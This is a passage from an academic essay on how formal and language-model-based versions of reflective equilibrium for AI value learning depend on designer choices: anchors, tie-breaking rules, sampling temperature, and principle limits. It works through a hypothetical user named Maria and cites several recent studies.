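Even if every equilibrium is provisional, there is reason to treat mistakes that cannot be undone as worse than others. Under {s2}, Maria's assistant has no view about the diary. If her relatives ask to read it, the assistant can refuse and change its answer after the next run, but it cannot undo showing them the diary. The designer could therefore have the assistant favour reversible actions wherever the latest run left a question open or decided it by a small margin. This caution is sensible, but it is itself a value judgement, and it does not help when every option is irreversible,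 as with a bet that closes tonight.

### What the next run counts as the starting point

A learner that treats its results as provisional will run again, and the designer has to decide what to measure faithfulness against when it does. The program can keep comparing Maria's commitments with her five original judgements, or it can use the result of the last run as the new starting point.

Suppose the weights are (0.55, 0.25, 0.20), and each run searches all the states for a global optimum. In the first run, {s2, s3} ties with {s1, s7}, and the learner adopts {s2, s3}. The table gives the scores in the second run for each theory, paired with commitments that match it.

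| Theory | Faithfulness to the original judgements | Faithfulness to the last result |
|---|---|---|
| {s2, s3} | 0.9908 | 0.9949 |
| {s2} | 0.9837 | 0.9959 |

With the original judgements as the anchor, the learner stays at {s2, s3}. With the last result as the anchor, it moves to {s2}, and Maria loses her judgement about the diary as well as the one about the climb. Measured against her original judgements, losing the diary judgement is her second loss, which counts three times as much as the first. Resetting the anchor to the last result leaves the climb out of the count, so the diary judgement counts as a first loss. The gain in systematicity is large enough to outweigh a first loss but not a second.

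Each run with a reset anchor begins with perfect faithfulness, so the learner moves only if account and systematicity together improve by at least as much as faithfulness falls. Over many runs, it therefore drifts towards simple theories that fit its own latest commitments, and the original judgements affect only where it started. In this example the drift ends quickly, because {s2} gets a perfect score in the third run. A larger pool would leave room for more losses, each small compared with the run before, which is how Armstrong's compassionate man ended up caring about rocks.

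A better search makes the problem worse here. A program that alternates between adjusting the theory and adjusting the commitments would stay at {s2, s3} even with the reset anchor, because dropping s3 as a principle lowers the score until Maria also stops believing it. Only a program that can change both at once reaches {s2}.

Keeping the original anchor forever also causes problems, because people change their minds. If Maria reconsiders privacy and decides that close relatives may read the diary, a learner that still holds her to her first answer is no longer faithful to her. The philosopher David Copp criticised reflective equilibrium for letting its standard of justification drift as a person's views change, while its defenders reply that a belief can become better justified as those views develop. Elgin's test, which Baumberger and Brun quote, is whether a position is as reasonable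 as any available alternative in light of "the relevant antecedent commitments", a phrase that allows either a fixed or an updated anchor.

Beisbart and Brun defend updating, arguing that a person may start a new round of reflection with beliefs she inferred from a theory in an earlier round, and that new commitments with some credibility of their own can emerge along the way. But they want limits on revision so that she does not end up changing the subject. Resetting the anchor lets small revisions add up to a change that such limits are meant to prevent.

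Their argument for updating concerns beliefs that a person has come to hold. But the value learner inferred that helping with the climb is wrong, and Maria may never have heard of that conclusion. Using it as the next starting point treats the program's output as evidence of what she thinks. A safer rule would keep her original judgements and add or replace one only when she herself says something new. Even then, her new answers may not be independent of the earlier runs. If the assistant has spent a year refusing to plan dangerous climbs, and Maria now says that it should refuse, she may have changed her mind or merely got used to the refusals.

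## Choosing among several equilibria

A run can pass every stopping test and still leave the designer with a choice, because another run from the same judgements may reach a different equilibrium. In Maria's baseline case, the equivalent of a coin flip selects {s1} or {s2}, which determines whether her assistant puts the user's choices or the user's welfare first. The two results agree only on s5, that the assistant should give the user a true test result.

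### Ties at the end and ties along the way

Several final states can tie for the highest score. Options can also tie during a run, when the program picks its next theory or set of commitments, and each choice leads to a different sequence of steps. Maria's baseline case has both kinds of tie. The re-models documentation shows no further ties after her first step, where {s1, s7} leads to {s1} and {s2, s3} leads to {s2}, so the random draw that settles her result happens before the program has revised any of her judgements.

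The two kinds of tie need not match. Suppose the designer had asked Maria only about the climb and the bet, so that she starts with s4 and s6. No single principle implies both. Four states then tie for first place at about 0.998, with the theories {s1}, {s2}, {s4} and {s6}, each matched by its own content. A program that searches every state finds all four, but a run can reach only {s4} and {s6}. These two tie at the first step, while the general principles, {s1} and {s2}, score lower because they imply several things Maria has no view on yet, and each of these lowers their account score.

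Some ties between equally good next steps don't affect the outcome. When re-models ran the variant that changes one sentence at a time, starting from P's three judgements, the variant had to break such ties at random. It still ended with the same commitments as the original version, which had no ties to break.

When several options tie for best, the original model keeps its current theory or commitments if they are among them, and otherwise picks one of the tied options at random. Freivogel points out that the path matters in this model only through these random choices, because each step compares every candidate at once. In a variant that changes one sentence at a time, the order of the changes could also matter.

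The starting theory is another hidden setting in the formal specification. For simplicity, Beisbart and colleagues let a run begin with an arbitrary theory. If that theory is {s2, s3}, it is among the best options at Maria's first step, so the program keeps it and always ends at {s2}. Beisbart and colleagues also leave open whether a program should follow every branch instead of picking one at random.

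Random draws also make a designer's tests less reliable. When a few settings of the weights share the same global optima, the designer can infer the result for the settings between them. Freivogel (2023) shows in *Virtuously Circular* that this inference fails for single runs with random draws. His counterexample uses Maria's five judgements to show that two settings can lead to the same end state while a setting between them does not.

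### How many results to expect

Maria's example is symmetrical by design, but such ties were also fairly common in Freivogel's simulations. Of his 26,000 random starting points, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those reached exactly one. The other 23 per cent reached several, although each run had a single set of judgements, arguments and weights. At four other settings of the weights, the share with several was between 17 and 22 per cent.

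In 2,444 pairs of starting points with the same arguments, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were the same in 648 of these pairs, or 27 per cent. Freivogel calls this share respectable for positions that a computer picked at random, but he expects it to fall as more people join the comparison.

These figures exclude the nearly half of starting points that reached no full equilibrium. A deployed program would also have to act on those results, so the figures do not show how often it would face a choice.

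Freivogel expects more ties on realistic topics. One philosopher's application of the method to a precautionary principle involved more than a hundred elements, which would allow at least 3¹⁰⁰ sets of commitments, a number with 48 digits. That expectation seems right for a model that gives every judgement the same weight. If the designer recorded how strongly people hold each judgement, exact ties would probably become rare. Some equilibria would still be separated by narrow margins, and small errors in measuring those strengths would then determine which one is chosen, a choice now made by random draw.

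Reflective equilibrium can lead to several results, but the number is far from unlimited. When Freivogel tried every possible starting position on 30 sets of arguments, a median of 870 positions per set reached a full equilibrium, but the median number of different equilibria was only 22. This counts against the objection that the method has as many outcomes as users.

A narrower version of the charge holds. In all 30 cases, every sentence in the pool was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its negation. Any claim could therefore be rejected, given sufficiently varied starting points. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the starting points included every combination of views without a flat contradiction, however odd. The results from a single starting point almost never included both sides of every question; this happened in only 8 of 30,879 runs. Maria's two results include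 both sides of four of the seven questions.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a whole community. Although Baumgaertner and Lassiter guaranteed that each member would reach an equilibrium and placed many constraints on how members deliberate, they found it surprisingly hard for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Neither this model nor the previous one gives a designer much reason to hope that reflection alone will bring users to one shared result.

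### The dispute over convergence

Peter Singer objected to reflective equilibrium in 1974 on the grounds that people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that even if any given person would always reach the same equilibrium, different people would still reach very different ones. If opposite views can both be in equilibrium, being in equilibrium does not seem enough to justify a view.

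Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson traced the problem to the process itself, in which one person could reach different equilibria because of the order in which she makes her adjustments, or because nothing settles which of several permissible adjustments she should make. Maria's first step is a clear case of this, since her judgements, the arguments and the weights are the same on both branches and only the draw differs.

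According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls had already accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection may affect which principles she settles on. Many defenders of the method now embrace this conclusion. Catherine Elgin and Tanja Rechnitzer hold that more than one position can be justified. Michael DePaul expects reflection to lead people to a small number of views that still differ significantly, and Freivogel's 22 results roughly fit that description. Freivogel thinks uniqueness is too strict a standard and doubts that any plausible constraints would secure it.

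Critics call this relativism. T. M. Scanlon replies that finding two positions equally well supported is a pluralist verdict, which can be as objective as finding one better. He also notes that a person can be justified in holding a principle, given the reasons available to her, without the principle itself being justified. Much of the pluralist position is easier to accept as a claim about whether people are justified. If Maria reflected carefully and settled on s1, it would be harsh to call her unreasonable because she might have settled on s2.

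Pluralism is less helpful to someone who has to deploy a single system, because that system must decide about the bet. Pluralism implies that neither equilibrium would be a mistake, but gives no reason to act on one rather than the other. The designer also cannot justify the choice by appealing to Maria's own reflection, because she has not reflected her way to either equilibrium. And if one system serves a million people, a choice that would be harmless in one person's private reflection becomes a policy for all of them.

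### Ways to break the tie

Swapping s1 with s2, s3 with s7, and s4 with s6 leaves all the links between sentences and all of Maria's starting judgements unchanged. A rule that uses only links and judgements therefore cannot break the tie between her two results. It also has to use chance, the history of the run, the order of a list, the meaning of the sentences or new information.

| Rule | Result for Maria |
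|---|---|
| Draw at random | {s1} or {s2}, with equal chances |
| Keep the current option | the result her starting theory leads to, if that theory is among the best; otherwise a random draw |
| Take the first in the program's list | {s1} every time |
| Add a criterion: prevent lasting harm | {s2} |
| Add a criterion: interfere as little as possible | {s1} |
| Act only on what the results share | s5 and nothing else |
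| Keep both results and let them vote | s3, s5 and s7, with a tie on everything else |
| Ask the people concerned | depends on whom the designer asks |

**Random draw.** A random draw favours neither principle in Maria's original pool, but it gives each tied theory an equal chance, so a value expressed by more of them is more likely to win. Suppose the designer adds a reworded copy of s1, "The assistant should never override the user's choices about their own life", with the same links as s1, and marks the two as implying each other. Three theories now tie at the first step: {s2, s3} and two that each pair the reminder with one wording of the principle about choices. The draw selects that principle with a probability of two thirds, although Maria's views have not changed.

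The designer also has to decide how often to draw. A single draw for everyone gives all users the same assistant, with a one in two chance that it puts welfare first for people who would have hated that. A draw for each user means two people with identical judgements can get opposite assistants. A fresh draw for each request would be worse. Maria's assistant would then have a one in four chance of both refusing to plan the climb and placing the bet. That would overturn her original judgement in both cases, which neither equilibrium does.

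**Keeping the current option** makes an assistant predictable, which users who rely on it will value. But it also favours whatever came first, for whatever reason. At the weights (0.30, 0.55, 0.15), for example, Maria could equally well keep the reminder or her refusal of the bet under s1. But the run began with the theory {s1, s7}, which includes the reminder as a principle and contradicts her judgement about the bet. She has already reversed that judgement by the time the tie arises, so the rule keeps the reminder. She ends up believing the assistant should place the bet, and no run can reach the equally good state in which she still thinks it should refuse.

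A programmer who overlooks ties may write a search that keeps whichever of the tied theories it finds first. If the program goes through theories in numerical order, it reaches {s1, s7} before {s2, s3}, so it gives priority to the user's choices for every user who shares Maria's judgements, only because the designer listed that principle first.

Rounding can have a similar effect. The example code in re-models' tutorial treats two scores as tied only if they are exactly equal, but computers store most decimal fractions approximately. Freivogel found gaps in his plots at weights where neighbouring results should tie, and he attributes them to rounding errors. At weights of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), Maria's one-principle and two-principle states tie in exact arithmetic, so a rounding error could determine how many principles she has. The designer could treat scores as tied when they are close enough,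 but would then have to choose a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.002 at the published weights, the state in which Maria adopts s1 and keeps the reminder as an unexplained conviction would join the tie.

Breaking the tie with a second criterion seems the most principled option, since the designer can give a reason for the result. But the obvious neutral criteria don't separate the two equilibria, because each has one principle, implies six sentences, reverses one of Maria's judgements and drops another. A criterion that separates them has to refer to what the sentences are about. If the designer prefers results that prevent lasting harm, they would choose the welfare equilibrium, because the climb could kill the user and the bet would ruin them. If they prefer results that interfere less with people's lives, they would choose the equilibrium based on choices. Either criterion is defensible,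 but each assumes an answer to the question that divided the two equilibria.

**Shared content.** The assistant could act only on what all the equilibria support. Rawls later hoped for something similar in politics, an "overlapping consensus" in which people with different moral outlooks support the same principles for different reasons. Reporting a test result has this kind of support, because the user has asked for it and it serves the user's welfare. But Maria's results share only s5, and an assistant that acted on nothing else would refuse both the climb and the bet, just as the welfare principle requires.

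A looser version would act on anything that at least one result supports and none contradicts. That adds the diary and the reminder, so the assistant would follow three of Maria's original judgements and have no view on the other two. This is probably the best automatic rule for a single user, but it is much less useful for a diverse population. In Freivogel's 30 cases, where every sentence and its negation appeared in some result, both versions would leave the assistant with no views.

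**Keeping every result.** The re-models code can store every branch, so a designer need not discard any equilibrium. This keeps the disagreement visible, and an assistant could use it to warn the user that a request is contested. The designer must still choose a rule for acting on several results at once. If the system takes a sentence-by-sentence vote between Maria's two equilibria, it reaches the same three judgements as the looser sharing rule and ties on the climb and the bet.

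Where the results do not split evenly, the voting rule matters. *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* describes a program that combines several ethical worldviews to decide how to spend money. In its example about infectious diseases, all worldviews have equal representation. When the voting rule maximises total value across them, vaccine projects get a slight majority of the funds. With the same worldviews but a rule that makes the least satisfied one as well off as possible, the money shifts towards antiviral drugs, which two of them strongly favour.

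**Asking the people concerned.** The program could show Maria both results and ask her to choose. Her answer would add information that could break the tie. She might say that her judgement about the bet matters far more to her than the others. The designer could then count it twice, and {s2} would win for a reason she gave. She might also reject both results and say that she never wanted a single principle, which would be a reason to revisit the weights. Her answer could depend on which result she sees first, so the program should at least vary the order.

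The designer still has to decide whom to ask. Q, whose father gambles, would want a say in what the assistant does for his father, and the father might object that it is none of Q's business. If the designer asks only the user, someone about to place a ruinous bet will probably choose the assistant that places it. s1 also recommends letting the user decide, so a rule of asking only the user already favours one of the two principles it is supposed to choose between.

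## The same choices in methods built on language models

In the formal model, someone has to write the sentence pool by hand and decide which sentences imply which. A language model, a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict text, could do this work. It has already learned which views tend to go together, and Maria could answer its questions in her own words. The four choices remain, but many of them are made in the training data, sampling settings and prompts, where few people would look for a value judgement.

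### Training from written principles

Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that companies already train language models in a way that resembles wide reflective equilibrium. The main example is Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then trains on the revisions. Next, an AI judge uses the constitution to compare answers, and the model trains to produce the kind the judge favours.

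| Wide reflective equilibrium | Counterpart in training, according to Brophy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered judgements | the raw text the model first learns from |
| Considered judgements | people's rankings of answers, hand-picked examples, first drafts of the constitution |
| Principles | the constitution, the goals of the reward model, the behaviour that training produces |
| Background theories | ethics, law and science, but also constitutions, system prompts and reward models |
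| Mutual adjustment | repeated rounds of training, testing and correction |

The constitution appears in three of these rows, which makes it unclear what could overturn it. In Maria's case, a principle about promises gave way to a firm judgement about the hospital. Brophy notes that a constitution may stay fixed throughout training, so that answers change to fit the principles. If the formal model were run with its theory fixed at {s1}, Maria's view of the bet could likewise never count against the principle.

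Brophy acknowledges that parts of the mapping are only analogy. A model's outputs are not beliefs, and its parameters are not principles that anyone has endorsed. Background theories are supposed to have independent support, whereas the model receives a constitution as a set of instructions. Companies mostly want safe behaviour rather than justified moral belief. Most importantly, the designers, not the model, do the reflecting. The two procedures are still similar, but the similarity is incomplete while the principles cannot change.

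To complete it, Brophy suggests a program that scores how well a model's moral judgements fit the constitution and several ethical theories. If conflict persisted, people would review the constitution. The designer would have to decide how much conflict is too much, which is a stopping rule, and build a scoring program for each theory, which Brophy warns could oversimplify the theory.

### Coherence as joint probability

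In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) have the language model itself do the adjusting. They want to explain why models can become more accurate without new correct answers to learn from. They also present their method as a version of reflective equilibrium that can run on real language models. Earlier formal versions used very simple sets of beliefs and mostly involved no learning.

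The method starts with a list of questions and one current answer to each. The coherence of the answers is

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

Each P is a probability under a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. In theory the order of the questions doesn't matter, but for real language models this holds only approximately. The negative of the coherence is the number of bits needed to encode the answers most efficiently, so a coherent set of answers compresses well.

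Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about which sauce to have with burgers and with fries. The table gives the probability of each pair of answers.

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

mayo with both: log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74

mustard and ketchup: log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51

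Mayo for both questions is the most coherent pair of answers, although mayo is not the most popular answer to either. For burgers, mayo has a probability of 0.30, and mustard has 0.35.

The same thing can happen to Maria. Suppose a pretrained model gives these probabilities to the possible pairs of views on the climb and the bet:

| | Refuse the bet | Place the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the climb | 0.20 | 0.35 |
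| Decline to help | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Maria would help with the climb and refuse the bet. Both are the more popular answers, with probabilities of 0.55 for helping and 0.60 for refusing. But together they score only log₂ 0.20 ≈ −2.32, while declining to help and refusing the bet scores log₂ 0.40 ≈ −1.32. The program would therefore favour the verdicts of the welfare principle. If the probability of that pair (0.40) were swapped with the probability of helping and accepting the bet (0.35), the program would favour the verdicts of the principle about choices.

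In the formal model these two principles tied. Here the pretrained model breaks the tie, because it supplies the standard for what fits with what. It learned that standard from people whom nobody selected for the purpose. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026), an essay on whether language models could judge impartially, points out that training text is not a democratic sample. Literate, wealthy and well-connected people produce and preserve more of it, English is privileged, and marginalised groups often appear only in outsiders' descriptions. A designer who gives standing to Maria, P and Q therefore also gives it to everyone who wrote the training text, in unknown proportions.

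How the designer divides up the answers also matters, as it did with the sentence pool. If "ketchup" and "other" counted as one answer for fries, mustard with that answer would have a probability of 0.35 and beat mayo with both. So when people answer in free text, a view that everyone words the same way has an advantage over an equally common view with many wordings. Qiu and colleagues expect a good model to treat answers with the same meaning similarly when it predicts other answers. That helps, but it does not add up the probabilities of the different wordings.

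### Resampling and temperature

Even for a modest list of questions, no program could score every combination of answers. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique that changes one answer at a time:

1. Pick a question at random.
2. Draw a new answer to it from the model's probabilities, given the current answers to all the other questions.
3. Replace the old answer and repeat.

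A setting called β, the inverse of the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours likely answers. The program raises each probability to the power β and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the long run, each set of answers turns up in proportion to its joint probability raised to the same power. For the sauces, this gives:

| β | Share of the time with mayo for both |
|---|---|
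| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 10 | 98% |

If the probabilities stood for people, β = 1 would reproduce the mix of views in the population, while β = 10 would give nearly all the probability to a 30 per cent minority whose answers happen to fit together. The designer of a value learner would have to choose between these, and could easily mistake the choice for a technical detail. As β grows without limit, only the most coherent sets remain, and if several tie, the program chooses among them at random.

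These are long-run shares, and a real run may not last long enough to reach them. Qiu and colleagues trace one round that starts with mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. With ketchup on the fries, the burger gets mustard or "other" with equal probability and never mayo. With mustard on the burger, the fries never get mayo either. From this starting point the program can't reach the best pair, because it would have to change both answers at once. The formal model can get stuck at a fixed point for the same reason.

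Giving the mixed pairs a small probability, say 0.001 each, makes it possible to leave the starting pair. A new draw for the burger then has about a 1 in 350 chance of being mayo at β = 1, but only about 1 in 1.8 billion at β = 4. So the settings that most favour the best pair also make it hardest to find, and in practice the starting answers decide the result. Qiu and colleagues warn that sampling at low temperatures (high β) can be slow to explore, and they keep β moderate.

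### What plays the part of faithfulness

In the full version of the theory, people have labelled some questions with the right answers, and the program looks for the set of answers with the highest score:

score = share of labels matched − √((2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

Here "bits" is the length of the description, N is the number of labels, and δ is the accepted risk that the accompanying guarantee fails. Matching the labels corresponds to faithfulness, and a short description corresponds roughly to systematicity. There are no separate weights, but N acts as one. Suppose set A matches every label and takes 200 bits, set B matches 90 per cent and takes 50 bits, and δ is 0.05.

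| | Score with 1,000 labels | Score with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Set B | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With 1,000 labels, the program overrides 100 of people's answers to get a shorter description, but with 10,000 labels it overrides none. The weight simplicity gets relative to people's judgements therefore depends on how many judgements the designer collected.

In practice, Qiu and colleagues usually leave out the first term and maximise coherence alone, reasoning that the pretrained model has already absorbed the labels. They conjecture that the two versions give the same result if the number of unlabelled questions is right. Too many can overwhelm the labels, and too few bring little benefit. If the conjecture is right, a value learner's designer would be setting the weight of people's judgements each time they added new questions.

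### How far to push coherence

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems with a small, one-billion-parameter language model. Each run covered 100 problems over 40 rounds. In each round, some of the current answers served as examples while the model answered the remaining problems again. With a quarter of the answers as examples, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent, although nobody told the model which answers were right. In a second set of runs, accuracy on 200 separate problems rose from about 30 per cent to between 38 and 40 per cent.

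These gains depended on reusing examples from the first round. When the program drew new answers using only the latest examples, some runs converged on a narrow set of answers that were consistent with each other but often wrong. Qiu and colleagues therefore drew half of the new answers using the first-round examples. This resembles faithfulness in the formal model, and someone again had to choose the share.

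The harm from running too long is less clear than the first results suggest. In those results, each run's best round averaged 45.9 per cent, about ten points above the final figure, but choosing the best round of each run favours rounds that did well by chance. In the second set of runs, the average across all runs peaked at 45.7 per cent and ended at 44.9.

A test of style gave a more worrying result. Qiu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. After 2,048 rounds of resampling, the 12 scientific answers had taken on the style of the 4 emotional ones. Asked about photosynthesis, the model wrote "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose the setup that showed the effect most clearly, and two others gave weaker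 results in the same direction. A value learner with this tendency could spread the tone or outlook of a few of Maria's answers to all the others, even if most of her answers were different.

Qiu and colleagues also describe in theory how pushing coherence too far can go wrong. If the pretrained model differs slightly from what the designer wants, accuracy should fall only a little, but the result can depart arbitrarily far from the intended values. They recommend stopping when a desired property starts to decline, raising the temperature, or using fewer questions. All three remedies assume that the designer can measure that property, but for values, as Armstrong noted, there is no ideal result to measure against.

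### What the accuracy guarantee covers

Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the set of answers with the highest score satisfies

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

where G is twice the number of bits the pretrained model needs to describe the correct answers, plus log₂ e. If the correct answers take 100 bits and δ is 0.05, then 10,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of at least 80 per cent, and 1,000 labels guarantee only 36 per cent. A pretrained model that finds the correct answers more predictable gives a better guarantee. Qiu and colleagues are careful to add that this concerns the worst case, and that they have not compared their method with its rivals in practice.

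The proof assumes that a correct set of answers exists and that the labels come from it. This assumption is safe for arithmetic, but if people's values are partly constructed, there may be no such set until the procedure has run. The obvious substitutes do not help much. If Maria's present answers are treated as correct, every revision counts as an error, and the guarantee covers only how well the program predicts what she would already say. If the answers she would give after reflection are treated as correct, nobody has any labels, because she has not yet reflected and might end up at either {s1} or {s2}.

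Qiu and colleagues have evidence that coherence can track truth. They had GPT-5 write both honest and deliberately misleading solutions to advanced mathematics problems. A very small model scored the misleading solutions higher when it judged each solution alone, but the honest ones scored higher when it measured how much related solutions helped to predict each other. Qiu and colleagues suggest that someone making a false argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so the argument fits badly with other work on the same topic. But this signal cannot distinguish between Maria's two equilibria, because neither contains a contradiction that related cases could expose.

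They respond to the worry that the method might settle on a coherent falsehood by saying that the pretrained model's knowledge rules out most such falsehoods. They leave open whether it singles out one equilibrium. They add that people came to see the defence of slavery as wrong because it was inconsistent with new ideas such as universal human rights. That is plausible as history, but the defenders of slavery could also have restored consistency by rejecting universal rights, and many did. If a model were trained only on their writings, rejecting universal rights might well be the more coherent result.

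### Recovering principles from people's choices

A value learner could also use a language model to find the principles behind choices that people have already made. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model takes pairs of AI answers, labelled with the one people preferred, and proposes principles that would explain those preferences. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on three datasets with six language models. It measured how often the principles reproduced choices that had not been used to find them, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

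The limit on the number of principles is the most obvious counterpart of systematicity. Clifford and colleagues settled on 30 because accuracy hardly improved beyond 20 to 30 principles. On one dataset it even fell, as weaker principles began to outvote better ones. The designer therefore has a reason for the limit, unlike for the weight of 0.55 in the formal model, but the reason concerns predicting typical choices. A principle that matters greatly in rare cases adds almost nothing to average accuracy. Clifford and colleagues also tested an improved version of the method that discards any principle that applies to fewer than 2 per cent of the pairs, or 4 per cent in some runs. If ruinous bets come up in one conversation in a thousand, this version would discard a principle expressing Maria's judgement about them before the limit was applied.

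The length and wording of each principle also affect how simple the result is. The improved version prompts the language model to rewrite a principle after showing it cases where that principle fails. In one example, five of the first ten principles from the improved version contained "unless" or "except", and none of the first ten originals did. Each still counts as one principle, much as a single long sentence in Maria's pool could have stated all five of her judgements. The exceptions would disappear if the prompt asked for short principles, and there would be more of them if it asked for precise ones.

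| | Original method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reproduced, language model applying the principles | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices reproduced, majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between these two ways of deciding | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two models agree on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Two models agree on which answer it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

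The improved principles work better under a majority vote, but different models' judgements about when the principles apply match slightly less often. Clifford and colleagues attribute this to the principles' greater complexity. They also found that a single model asked twice which answer a principle favours gave the same judgement about 80.5 per cent of the time, so only part of the disagreement between models is noise.

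The third row matters most for a value learner. With the same list of principles, a language model and a majority vote produced different decisions in more than a fifth of cases, even after the improvement. The list doesn't include weights for conflicting principles, so whatever applies the list has to supply them. If Maria kept all her judgements as separate principles, her assistant would still need a rule for weighing them whenever two conflicted in a new case.

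A designer who wants an easily understood rule might also choose a small decision tree, which asks one question after another. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 16,384 end points to reproduce a majority vote of 29 principles exactly. It needs only 59 to reproduce a strict ranking, in which the highest-ranked principle that applies decides the case. Small trees therefore tend towards rankings. In the tests with improved principles, the trees agreed with a ranking 95.5 per cent of the time and with a majority vote 83.7 per cent of the time. A designer who asks for a readable rule would make it more likely that one value always overrides another.

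Ties appear in these results too. On one dataset, two language models generated lists that reproduced 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of people's choices. One list was largely about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the other leaned towards practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The difference in accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either list, but an assistant trained on one could behave quite differently from an assistant trained on the other. Within a list, a tied vote goes to whichever answer comes first.

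### Optimisation without reasons

Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, use reflective equilibrium to think about conflicts such as a legal adviser's duty of confidentiality and the duty to prevent harm. To move the point at which an AI adviser would break a confidence, they propose training it on

total reward = α × (fit with the desired ethics) − β × (distance from the model's existing behaviour)

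The second term is a kind of faithfulness to what the model already does, not to anyone's considered judgements. This β is unrelated to temperature. The ratio of α to β sets the trade-off, and Asscher and Musolesi state that the evaluator chooses the standard of desired ethics subjectively.

They also warn against mistaking such a calculation for reflective equilibrium. Optimisation looks for the best solution to an objective specified in advance, whereas reflective equilibrium involves substantive revision of principles and judgements. The objection applies to the achievement function as much as to a language model. While Maria reflects, she might decide that having few principles matters less than she had thought. Neither program can make that change, because the value of simplicity is part of the objective and not one of the views under revision.

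The photosynthesis answers show how style can drift when revision needs no reason. The new style took over only because it was easier to predict from the other answers. A designer who takes the consequentialist view of the method could accept this, but would need an independent test of the result. Debate between two copies of a model comes closer to giving reasons, because each new argument responds to the opposing one. Qiu and colleagues show that debate is a special case of their method, where the two questions are why a claim is right and why it is wrong. But the process still settles on pairs of arguments that are likely to occur together, whether or not they are sound.

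Companies usually train a pretrained model further before deploying it, and this changes the standard of fit. Qiu and colleagues compared how well coherence under different models matched the public ratings of eight AI systems. As the models grew, the trend in this match was most favourable for purely pretrained models and least favourable for those trained on human preferences. The sample is small and ratings are a loose measure of truthfulness, but the result suggests that the same answers can be more or less coherent depending on which version of a model the designer uses.

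Neuman worries that this further training can produce what he calls "alignment-induced consensus". A model that has learned to acknowledge every perspective, avoid offence and recommend compromise may sound wise, but its single moderate answer hides that people fall into groups with incompatible values. If asked about Maria's assistant, such a model might reply that the assistant should respect the user's choices while caring about their welfare. Most people would accept that, but it does not settle what the assistant should do about either the climb or the bet. If the value learner treated the reply as evidence of what people agree on, it would record a consensus that its own training had created.

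Neuman argues for this without measuring it, but proposes ways to test it. Researchers could give a model the same dilemmas before and after each stage of training to see where its answers become less varied. They could also replace familiar groups with invented ones to check whether the model responds to people's circumstances or to labels it has learned. If the variety shrinks in the training after pretraining, a designer could go back to the pretrained model, though its answers would still reflect whoever wrote the most text. Neuman sees no neutral way to correct for that, because someone has to decide whether to weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion.

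## Whether these choices carry the designer's values

If Maria's assistant places a ruinous bet for a user, she could fairly ask whether it acts on her values or on those of the people who built it. Her complaint amounts to a short argument:

1. The values that the program produces depend on its settings.
2. Maria's judgements do not determine those settings.
3. The designer picks them.
4. So the values partly reflect the designer.

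"Settings" here means everything the designer fixes before the run, including the weights, sentence pool, filters, stopping rule and tie-break. Maria's judgements do not determine these settings, even if she also has views about method, such as a wish for a simple moral system. The program still needs a rule that turns this wish into a number, and her opinions on diaries and bets do not provide one. The designer could ask her about the rule too, but has to stop asking at some point and chooses when to do so.

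The conclusion is harder to assess, because "reflect" can mean at least three things.

| Reading | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The designer's choice changes the result. | The result changes when one setting changes and everything else stays the same. |
| Slant | The choice moves the result towards what the designer believes. | Designers with different beliefs get correspondingly different results from the same judgements. |
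| No mandate | The designer had no right to make the choice, or did not disclose it. | Facts about who agreed to the choice and who knew about it. |

A designer can influence the result without slanting it towards particular values, as when she breaks Maria's tie with a coin. She can also slant it with a mandate, if her users elected her to favour welfare. Default weights in public code are open to inspection, but the people whose judgements the code processes never agreed to them.

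Maria's example shows repeatedly that the designer's choices influence the result, but it provides no evidence of slant towards the designer's own values. The published simulations don't either, because they vary the settings and the starting judgements but never the designer. A test for slant might ask twenty designers with known moral views to set up the program independently for Maria's five judgements. If those who put welfare first reached {s2} more often than the others, that would show that designers' values slant the results.

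### Weights as positions in ethics

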